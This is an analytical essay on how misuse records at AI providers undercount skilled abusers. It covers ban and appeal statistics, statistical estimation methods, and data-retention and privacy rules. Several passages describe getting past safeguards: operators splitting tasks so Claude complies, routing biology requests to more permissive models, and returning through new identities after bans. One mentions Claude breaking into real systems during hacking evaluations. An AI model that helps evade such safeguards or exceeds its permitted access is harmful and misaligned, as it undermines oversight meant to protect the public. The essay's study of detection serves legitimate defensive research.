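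Suppose that 900 unskilled and 100 skilled people abuse a service. The provider detects 50% of the unskilled abusers and 5% of the skilled ones, so its records hold 450 unskilled abusers and 5 skilled ones. The skilled share of recorded cases is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.05}{100 \times 0.05 + 900 \times 0.50} = \frac{5}{455} \approx 1.1\%$$

Skilled abusers are 10% of all abusers but only 1.1% of the cases. Of the 545 people the provider missed, 95 (about 17%) are skilled. A team that plans its defences from the records alone would prepare for less skilled opponents than it faces.

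More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. With ten times as many abusers of both kinds, the records would hold 50 skilled people out of 4,550, which is still 1.1%. A skilled abuser is only a tenth as likely as an unskilled one to end up in the records, so true odds of 1 skilled abuser to 9 unskilled ones become 1 to 90 in the records.

Now suppose the provider detects 10% of the skilled abusers. The records then hold 10 of them instead of 5, so recorded skilled misuse has doubled although nobody has changed their behaviour. The records can also miss a real increase. If the number of skilled abusers doubles to 200 while their detection probability falls to 2.5%, the records still hold 5.

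Publication can reverse the bias. If the company publishes ten of its original 455 cases and includes all five skilled abusers because their cases are more interesting, skilled abusers make up half of the published cases. Readers would greatly overestimate how common skilled abuse is if they saw only threat intelligence reports, and underestimate it if they saw only the ban list. To correct for this, a researcher needs an independent estimate of how likely each group is to be caught.

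### Five cases from biology

The detection rates above are invented, but there is some reason to expect a gap like this. Anthropic argues that openly malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated actor, because a more capable one can present the same work as medicine or basic science. In September 2026 it published five cases of biological research that looked beneficial but could support weapons development. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm.

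| Who acted | What they wanted | What Claude contributed | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform giving dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models | Funding for one project that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Later, editing of research documents and code for the platform | Blocked the funding application |
| A researcher in an unsupported region | To study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design | Confined the work to weaker models |
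| One customer of a reseller | Funding for research on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | A complete draft application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | New painkillers and other drugs based on venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Largely let the work through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Design work, and progress reports that were vague about the substances | Largely let the work through |

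None of these cases involved open malice, so we can't use them to test Anthropic's argument by comparing open actors with discreet ones. The Iranian case is somewhat better evidence, because Claude refused most of the blunt requests but complied more often when the work was divided. A user may also have no bad intent to hide. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a researcher who believed this had used a chatbot, the record would have contained an honest description of a peaceful purpose.

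The classifier let the venom and toxin research through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these two researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned them for evading its regional restrictions, not for biological misuse, so a search of the bans by the reason code for biological misuse would miss them. The same toxin research from a supported country might not have led to a ban.

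A ban can change little, as the platform in the first case shows. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities.

The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that those requests didn't reach Claude. This would make Anthropic's records from the platform look safer, even if the scientists were asking for the same things. Anthropic could still follow some of this because Claude had written much of the code, which the developers presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A more careful operator could have used another model to write that code.

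### What the ban totals count

Anthropic's published totals appear to show a huge increase in misuse:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals overturned | Overturned share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

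Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban changed during this time. For late 2024 and early 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. From the second half of 2025, it also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy. The later totals may therefore include bans that the earlier ones left out, or Anthropic may have always counted these bans and only made the description more complete.

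The change came after Anthropic tightened its regional rules in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies in restricted regions were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule barred companies with majority owners in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* explains. A company could now break the rules because of who owned it, even if it used Claude for the same things as before.

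But the wider grounds don't explain the largest jump. The same wording covers both the 1.45 million bans and the 11.4 million that followed, so something else must have caused most of the nearly eightfold rise. There may have been more users, more abuse, more throwaway accounts per abuser, or more effort to find abusive accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes stepped-up efforts against relay services, which seem a plausible part of the explanation.

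Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so nobody outside can check. The published cases are little help here. The pools of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted for Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu come to about 12,000 accounts, or roughly 0.1% of the total for the half-year. (This leaves out Alibaba's second pool, whose size Anthropic didn't give.)

The child-safety figures show why a breakdown would be useful. Anthropic's count rose from 421 in late 2024 to more than 15,000 in early 2026. Anthropic began using classifiers alongside hash matching in the second half of 2025, but most of the 2026 reports still came from hash matches, so the classifiers account for only a small part of the rise. The counts aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counted pieces of content in the earlier periods and reports in 2026.

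Measuring misuse by revenue gives a different picture of scale from counting accounts, since one large reseller could matter more than a million free accounts. Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a planned share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that this figure covers only customers Anthropic had identified and includes breaches of commercial terms. It therefore isn't a base rate of harmful use.

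### Why overturned appeals are not an error rate

The low success rate of appeals doesn't establish that Anthropic bans far too readily, or that it was right in almost 90% of disputed cases. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, drew the first conclusion, arguing that most people who bother to appeal are genuine heavy users. Someone else could use the same numbers to argue for the second.

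Users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 accounts Anthropic banned, and the people who appeal aren't a random sample of banned users. Wrongly banned developers who depend on Claude have more reason to appeal than casual users or resellers with throwaway accounts. The appeal figures are compatible with an error rate of 1% among the roughly 11 million unappealed bans, which would be 110,000 mistakes, and also with a rate of 10%, which would be 1.1 million.

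A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, because the company is reviewing its own decision. Outside review is also difficult. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and online platforms in the EU. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed to judge their decisions.

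A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of the decisions covered by its first report. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that users won some of these cases by default because the platform sent no content. Anthropic might similarly restore an account because the user supplied new information, even if the ban was reasonable given the earlier evidence.

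These differences make comparisons between companies hard to interpret. The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Anthropic's 10.6% is much lower, but the EU figure includes decisions about individual posts. A company that reverses few decisions might also make few mistakes or be reluctant to admit them.

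The rise in Anthropic's own overturn share, from 3.3% to 10.6% in half a year, is equally ambiguous. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. A change in the mix of bans could also have raised the share, since users can probably show that Anthropic got their location wrong more easily than that it misjudged their intent. And because an appeal can come months after a ban, some of the 42,000 overturned decisions may be bans counted in the previous period's total.

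## Can the missing misuse be estimated?

A provider can estimate the missing misuse only in part. It can estimate how common ordinary misuse is by reading a random sample of conversations, and it can measure how often it catches the kinds of misuse it already knows about. For rare or well-hidden misuse, any estimate depends on assumptions that the provider's records can't confirm. Statisticians have long used the methods below to count things that are hard to observe, such as wild animals and unrecorded deaths. But as of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published an estimate of the misuse it fails to detect.

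### Reading conversations at random

In a *random audit*, a provider picks stored conversations at random, whether or not anything flagged them, and reviewers read them all. If they judge $k$ of $n$ conversations abusive, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{k}{n}$$

With 4 abusive conversations in a sample of 10,000, the rate is 0.04%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.10%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that is 10,000 to 100,000 abusive conversations daily. The range is wide, but unlike a count of bans, the estimate includes misuse that the classifiers missed.

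Reviewers can learn almost nothing about rare, severe misuse from an audit of this size. If one conversation in 10 million seeks serious help with a weapon, a sample of 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing one. When reviewers find no cases in a sample of $n$ conversations, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is about $3/n$, so with 10,000 conversations they could only conclude that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. They would have to read about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one that seeks such help.

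Larger samples are practical now that a model can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes random samples of about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups, with Claude answering a fixed set of questions about every conversation. Anthropic didn't design these studies to measure misuse, and they would measure it poorly. They left out business customers and API traffic, and to protect privacy they dropped any group of similar conversations that was too small. They could also overstate harm, because Claude's instructions slightly favoured descriptions that clearly named harmful behaviour.

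False alarms distort an audit of rare misuse, just as they do classifier flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily audits that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run for over a year, with a language model as the reviewer. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly condemns 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. A standard formula can correct for this:

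$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

Here $\theta_L$ is the rate the reviewer reports, $r$ is the share of real violations the reviewer recognises, and $f$ is the share of innocent items the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose the people who found 4 abusive conversations in 10,000 recognise 90% of abuse and wrongly flag 3 in 10,000 innocent conversations. The corrected rate is about 0.011%, roughly a quarter of the original 0.04%. If they wrongly flag 4 in 10,000, the corrected rate is zero. To measure $f$ that precisely, the provider would need tens of thousands of conversations it already knew were innocent.

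Reviewers also miss misuse that looks harmless. They would probably see nothing wrong with any one of the small tasks that the Iranian developer of surveillance tools gave Claude. Sampling whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, would help reviewers catch this kind of misuse.

An audit also cannot find anything outside the pool it draws from. Conversations under zero data retention are never in that pool, and a provider may leave out others by accident. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. It found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which Claude also had internet access.

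### Weighting the cases

Pinterest samples items unevenly to learn more from each review. Items with more views or a higher risk score from a classifier are more likely to be chosen, but a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The calculation then gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen. Dobi and colleagues found that the resulting rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the audits provide information that the reports don't.

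Private chats have no real equivalent of views, but a provider could use risk scores in the same way. Suppose it stores 1,000,000 conversations and a classifier rates 10,000 of them as risky. Staff read 5,000 of the risky ones and find 200 abusive. They also read 5,000 of the other 990,000 and find 2. Each abusive conversation found in the risky group represents 2 conversations, and each one found in the other group represents 198, so the estimated total is 400 + 396 = 796. About half of that estimate comes from the two conversations found in the low-risk group. If the staff had happened to find none or five there, the estimate would have been 400 or 1,390.

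A provider could also apply weights to its enforcement records. Each case $i$ counts as one divided by its detection probability $p_i$, which is why statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*:

$$\hat{N} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

For the 450 unskilled and 5 skilled abusers recorded in the earlier example, the weighted total is 450/0.5 + 5/0.05 = 900 + 100 = 1,000. If the probability for skilled abusers is 1% instead of 5%, the same five cases represent 500 people instead of 100. In an audit the provider sets the probabilities, but here it has to estimate them. The estimate for skilled abusers is likely to be the least reliable.

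The method cannot estimate misuse by people who have zero probability of being recorded, such as those who only run open-weight models privately, because no recorded case can be weighted to represent them.

A simpler version uses one average detection rate for everyone. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) applies it to false statements by language models, multiplying the number of statements a detector flags by its precision and dividing by its recall. For the classifier described earlier, which produced 5,095 flags at 1.9% precision and 95% recall, this correctly gives about 100 abusive accounts, but the provider has to know the recall first.

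### Comparing two lists

*Capture–recapture* gets around this by using a second source to estimate how much the first one misses. Ecologists developed it for counting animals, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two sources find $n_1$ and $n_2$ actors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one source finds 200 actors, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second source therefore found 15% of the first source's actors. If it also found 15% of the actors the first source missed, its 150 actors are 15% of the total, so the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different actors, so 680 are missing from both. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of about 980. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 95% interval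 runs from roughly 700 to 1,260.

The estimate is sensitive to anything that changes the overlap between the lists or puts the wrong people on a list. In each row below, the true number is 1,000.

| What happens | First list | Second list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources work independently | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| They share leads, which doubles the overlap | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |
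| They fail to recognise half of the actors they share | 200 | 150 | 15 | 2,000 |
| The second list also includes 50 innocent people | 200 | 200 | 30 | 1,333 |

Differences in skill cause another error, even when the sources are independent. If two sources each detect skilled and unskilled abusers at the rates in the earlier example, each list holds 455 people and the expected overlap is about 225, so the formula gives 919. That is only 8% below the true total of 1,000, but nearly all of the 81 missing people are skilled. A provider might reasonably accept an 8% error without realising that it had overlooked most of the skilled abusers.

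Some actors use several companies' models and can appear on more than one ban list. But the lists aren't independent, because companies share information about abuse. Microsoft gave OpenAI the leads for the hacking groups in their first joint disclosure, and Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners. This sharing inflates the overlap between lists, which makes the estimate of missing misuse too low.

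Abusers who use only one company's model instead make the estimate too high. Suppose 1,000 abusers use only company A's model, 1,000 use only company B's, and 500 use both. Each company independently catches 20% of the abusers on its own service, so each list has 300 names, with 20 in common. The formula gives 4,500 abusers, but the true total is 2,500.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes the same effect in two counts of citations. Authors needed to cite a result either by label or by name, so few citations appeared in both counts and the estimate was too high.

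The companies could avoid this error by comparing only abusers who use both models, but they can rarely tell who those people are. Case files sometimes contain clues, as when OpenAI saw a Chinese-language hacking group look into using DeepSeek. The companies would also need a shared way to recognise the same actor, and to record for each case whether the lead came from a partner. Capture–recapture is conceivable because some actors use several models, but it is not yet workable without these measures.

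Published cases are too few to use instead. OpenAI's February 2026 report contains fewer than ten, so it might share no cases with another company's report, and the formula would then divide by zero. Public incident databases have more entries, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that two of the best known define incidents differently, and that one of them can split a single incident into several entries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public disclosures of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are.

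The nearest recent attempt concerns the actions of AI agents, not misuse by people. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate the number of actions missing from an agent's logs, in a test system where the true number was known. The method combined two activity logs with a record of what the agent had changed. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, the method's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277. When the method used only the two activity logs, which lost data in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs.

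Theodoro also simulated losses that were a fifth more common among actions the third record couldn't show. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Abusers who are good at evading every source could cause a similar error, and nothing in the result would show it.

Researchers who study other hidden populations face the same problem. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include about 62% to 81% of deaths on the route, but acknowledges that its method rests on assumptions that can't be tested. When lists tend to include the same cases, researchers can treat the estimated total as conservative. AI companies can't assume their estimates are conservative, because actors who use only one model push the estimated total up.

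### Planting test cases

A provider can measure detection more directly with a *seeded test*, in which staff imitate known misuse and see how much of it the enforcement team catches. If they plant $s$ cases and the team detects $d$, the estimated detection probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{d}{s}$$

If the team catches 60 of 100 imitation scam accounts, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. If it also caught 300 real accounts of the same kind, dividing by that rate suggests a total of 300/0.6 = 500. The team shouldn't know which accounts are tests, and the test accounts need realistic payment details, locations and histories because investigators use these as well as the conversations.

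The main weakness is that staff can only imitate misuse they know about, which is mostly misuse that somebody caught. Suppose they imitate the same mix of abusers as the 455 recorded in the earlier example, so that nearly all the imitations are unskilled. The provider would detect about 49.5% of them and estimate a total of 455/0.495, or 919. This is the same wrong estimate that capture–recapture produced, for the same reason. Staff can do better by inventing more careful abusers, but they won't know how closely these resemble the real ones.

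Anthropic ran something like an accidental seeded test when it searched the 133 million contractor exchanges that its biology filters had skipped. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

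The search evidently caught at least some dangerous-looking requests. But to calculate a detection rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many similar test transcripts Claude failed to flag, and The Next Web doesn't give that number. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would have been a useful further check, but not a conclusive one. The 62 transcripts in 133 million are about one in two million, and a sample of ordinary size would be unlikely to include anything that rare.

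### When past cases steer the search

Enforcement teams have limited time, so they tend to look where they found misuse before. Suppose two kinds of scam are equally common, but a team spends 60% of its hours on one and 40% on the other. Roughly 60% of the cases it finds will be of the first kind, so the way it divided its hours will appear correct. If the team then trains a classifier on those cases, automated detection can end up with the same imbalance.

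Researchers have studied this feedback loop in predictive policing, where police use software that analyzes past crime records to decide where to send officers. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. The estimates combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

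They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation that assumed officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. As those discoveries entered the records, the software predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was assumed and the survey was national, the study is better evidence of how the feedback loop works than of its exact size in Oakland.

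*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a mathematical model in which an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded so far. Only the visited neighbourhood can add to the records. If visits lead to a recorded crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the final split of visits depends on the starting records and on luck.

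In a simulation of two Oakland areas, the area with higher estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of police attention based on those estimates, but the model ended up giving it 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues found a simple correction. If officers go to a neighbourhood 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, and in the simulations it brought the model close to the right split. The proof assumes that the crimes officers discover on visits and the crimes residents report both follow the true crime rate.

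A model provider could use the same correction if it recorded how much effort went into each search. Unlike a police officer, who can visit only one neighbourhood at a time, a classifier can score all the traffic it has access to. The provider can also go back and sample stored conversations that nobody checked, which police can't do with past street activity. The loop is therefore likely to be strongest where the work depends on people, such as in choosing which classifiers to build and which accounts to investigate.

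Other parts of the policing research apply less well to chatbots. Lum and Isaac could check arrests against a health survey, but chatbot misuse has no obvious equivalent. User reports are a weaker check than the residents' reports in the model, because they rarely cover private chats. Abusers can also change their methods or move to another company once a provider starts looking for them, so a measured detection probability may be wrong a few months later.

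### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

Even a complete list of bans would leave out what the banned users would have done next. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are available for testing a new way of deciding.

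A method called contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then removes the defendants it rates riskiest until it releases as few people as a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases.

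A provider could try to estimate the missing misuse if it assigned flagged accounts to reviewers at random and some reviewers banned fewer than others. It would learn more about proposals to ban more accounts than about proposals to ban fewer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this asymmetry with small loans. If a new system would reject someone whom a loan officer approved, the lender can check the repayment record to see who was right. The lender can't do this if the system would approve someone whom the officer rejected, because no loan was made.

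Similarly, a provider can look at the later activity of accounts that a stricter rule would have banned, but it has no later activity for banned accounts that a more lenient rule would have spared. D'Amour describes recent work that bounds this uncertainty. The range of possible results grows with the share of cases that the old system rejected and the new one would accept. If a new rule would spare 2% of accounts that the old one banned, the provider has to assume that anywhere from none to all of those accounts would have gone on to cause harm.

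Statistical adjustment may not be enough to estimate the missing misuse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail in this setting, even when the records include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if every reviewer always bans a certain kind of account, no similar accounts stay open, so the probability of detecting later harm is zero and weighting can't help.

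The problem is also worse for providers than for courts. A court normally knows when a released defendant fails to appear, but a provider may not notice later misuse from an account it left open. To learn more, it could leave open a random few of its borderline, low-risk accounts and review all their later activity, but it couldn't responsibly do that with someone it suspected of planning violence.

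## What do privacy rules and promises to users allow?

Nearly all of these methods require a provider to keep conversations and have a person or a model read them, including the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Storing a conversation, letting staff read it, training a model on it, and passing it to someone outside the company each need a separate justification. A user might accept that a provider keeps a flagged conversation for a month in case of an investigation, but still object if a researcher reads it two years later or the police get a copy.

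### How long providers keep conversations

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. Claude's consumer products work much the same way, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets much longer periods for chats that automated systems flag. OpenAI may also keep data from banned accounts longer, and its *Europe privacy policy* gives no fixed limit. The Google column below describes Google's terms as they stood in 2025.

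| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| Consumer chats kept for longer | Data from banned accounts, with no fixed limit | Flagged chats, up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the classifier's scores | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years, detached from the account |
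| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out, with an exception for flagged chats | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity |
| Business traffic through the API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | At least 30 days for the most capable models | 55 days for abuse monitoring on the paid Gemini API |
| Training on business traffic | Only if the customer opts in | Only with explicit permission | Not on paid services |
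| Zero data retention | For approved customers, including on the most capable models | For the most capable models, only as a temporary option for eligible customers | By arrangement on Google's cloud platform |

If Anthropic keeps flagged chats and their classifier scores for as long as its policy allows, it deletes the text after two years and the scores five years later. During those five years, nobody can reread a chat to check whether the classifier mistook a novelist's dialogue for a real threat. An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods, even if a reviewer later disagrees with it, and most flags for a rare kind of misuse may be wrong.

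A court can override a provider's terms. In 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, recounts this in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it never had their data.

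### Does detection require stored conversations?

Anthropic argues that it needs to retain data to detect some abuse of its most capable models. Since June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as repeated probing of the safeguards or a state-sponsored espionage campaign. The published cases support this. For example, a system that discarded each request after scoring it would have had little chance of connecting the tasks that GTG-1002 gave Claude.

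Because of the rule, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, the first widely available model it covered. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, it agreed that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but promised to look for them without keeping customers' text where its staff could read it. Its Private Safety Processing scans conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure, or stored on OpenAI's and encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and the customer receives the details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later described a similar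 planned system, with storage in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention.

So the two companies agree that someone has to keep a record of earlier requests, and they disagree less than they first did about who should keep it. The difference is also smaller than their promises suggest, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers. When reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk, OpenAI can give a customer advance notice, then store and read the content that its classifiers flag on the affected models.

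DeepLearning.AI fairly objected that both designs still require software the provider wrote to unlock and read the data, even if no employee does. It also pointed out that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper that provides some of the missing detail but does not replace an audit.

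These designs would be better for protecting customers than for research. A category and a severity rating are hardly more informative than a classifier score, and a researcher can't use them to work out what the AI contributed. Sending flags to the customer is also risky, since the customer could be the abuser. This is a bigger worry with an unknown reseller than with a large bank, where stolen credentials are the more likely problem and the bank has good reason to act on a warning.

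The civil-liberties objection is strongest against the longer retention periods. People who were only suspected of something can remain on file for years, perhaps without knowing it, and Anthropic's overturned bans suggest that some of them did nothing wrong. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that indiscriminately keeping fingerprints and DNA in a police database from people who had been suspected of crimes but never convicted violated their right to private life. The court also worried about the stigma of treating innocent people like convicted ones. The same concern applies to stored chat logs, although the ruling binds states, not companies, and a chat log differs from a DNA profile.

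Anthropic's argument for a 30-day window doesn't justify keeping a score for seven years. A provider has reason to remember banned actors for longer than 30 days, because some return under new identities. It needs identifiers and a short account of confirmed misuse to recognize them. It has much less reason to keep someone's score when a reviewer has dismissed the flag.

### Who may read them

OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user has opted out. The first reason clearly covers an investigator who opens a flagged chat. It may not cover a researcher who samples conversations at random to estimate how common misuse is, because most of those users aren't suspected of anything. If the researcher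 relies on model improvement instead, the sample must exclude users who opted out of training, and people with something to hide may be more likely to opt out.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the business traffic the company retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged, and every access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Under rules like these, any study of unflagged conversations has to rely largely on automated analysis.

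Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built such a reader at Anthropic and described it in *Clio*. It works in several steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
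3. Another model gives each group a title and description, after comparing examples inside the group with similar ones outside it.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Related groups go under broader headings, so an analyst can start from "writing for business" and move down to something much narrower.

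To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, each belonging to a known category. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting by topic, but much weaker evidence that Clio can find people who disguise what they are doing, because the artificial users had no reason to hide their purpose from the summariser.

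Clio has also found real abuse by a network of automated accounts. The accounts used similar prompts to produce spam meant to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a scam run from 30 accounts would not appear in the results unless Clio merged it into a larger group, and a lone person planning an attack would never form a group. Anthropic can relax such limits when it uses Clio for enforcement, and authorised staff can then trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. This makes Clio more useful for catching abusers, but users' privacy then depends on access controls rather than on the anonymity of the results.

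Hierarchical summarisation, Sumers and colleagues' method for monitoring Claude's use of computers, usually covers one user at a time. It can therefore catch a single abuser whom Clio would miss, while staff still read little raw text. But the resulting summary describes one identifiable person's behaviour and apparent intent, which could be more intrusive than any single message in the log. A provider could reasonably use Clio for questions about the whole population and reserve summaries of individual users for when something has already raised suspicion.

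### Training on flagged conversations

Anthropic tells consumers that it won't use their chats for future training if they turn off the model improvement setting. But according to the privacy policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic will still use flagged conversations for model improvement in order to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". An earlier, archived version of the policy had a narrower exception, for improving the detection and enforcement of Anthropic's usage rules and training models for its Trust and Safety team. The later wording seems to leave room for training Claude itself to respond differently to risky requests.

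OpenAI's consumer help page describes the opt-out without a comparable exception. However, OpenAI lists preventing misuse and improving its models as separate purposes, and it might argue that training a misuse classifier counts as preventing misuse. Users of either service would have to read the terms closely to learn whether a wrongly flagged chat could end up in a training set.

When users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, it keeps those chats in de-identified form for up to five years. De-identification removes names, account numbers and similar details, but what people write about can still reveal who they are. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with the usernames replaced by numbers. Reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. A chat log can contain far more detail than a search query, and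 scam conversations are especially sensitive because they may include the names, photographs and bank details of victims who never used the service.

Training is another way such details can leak. A language model learns to predict each next word in its training text. General patterns of English help it predict an ordinary sentence, but not a phone number. To predict the number well, the model has to store the digits in some form, and someone may later be able to get it to reproduce them.

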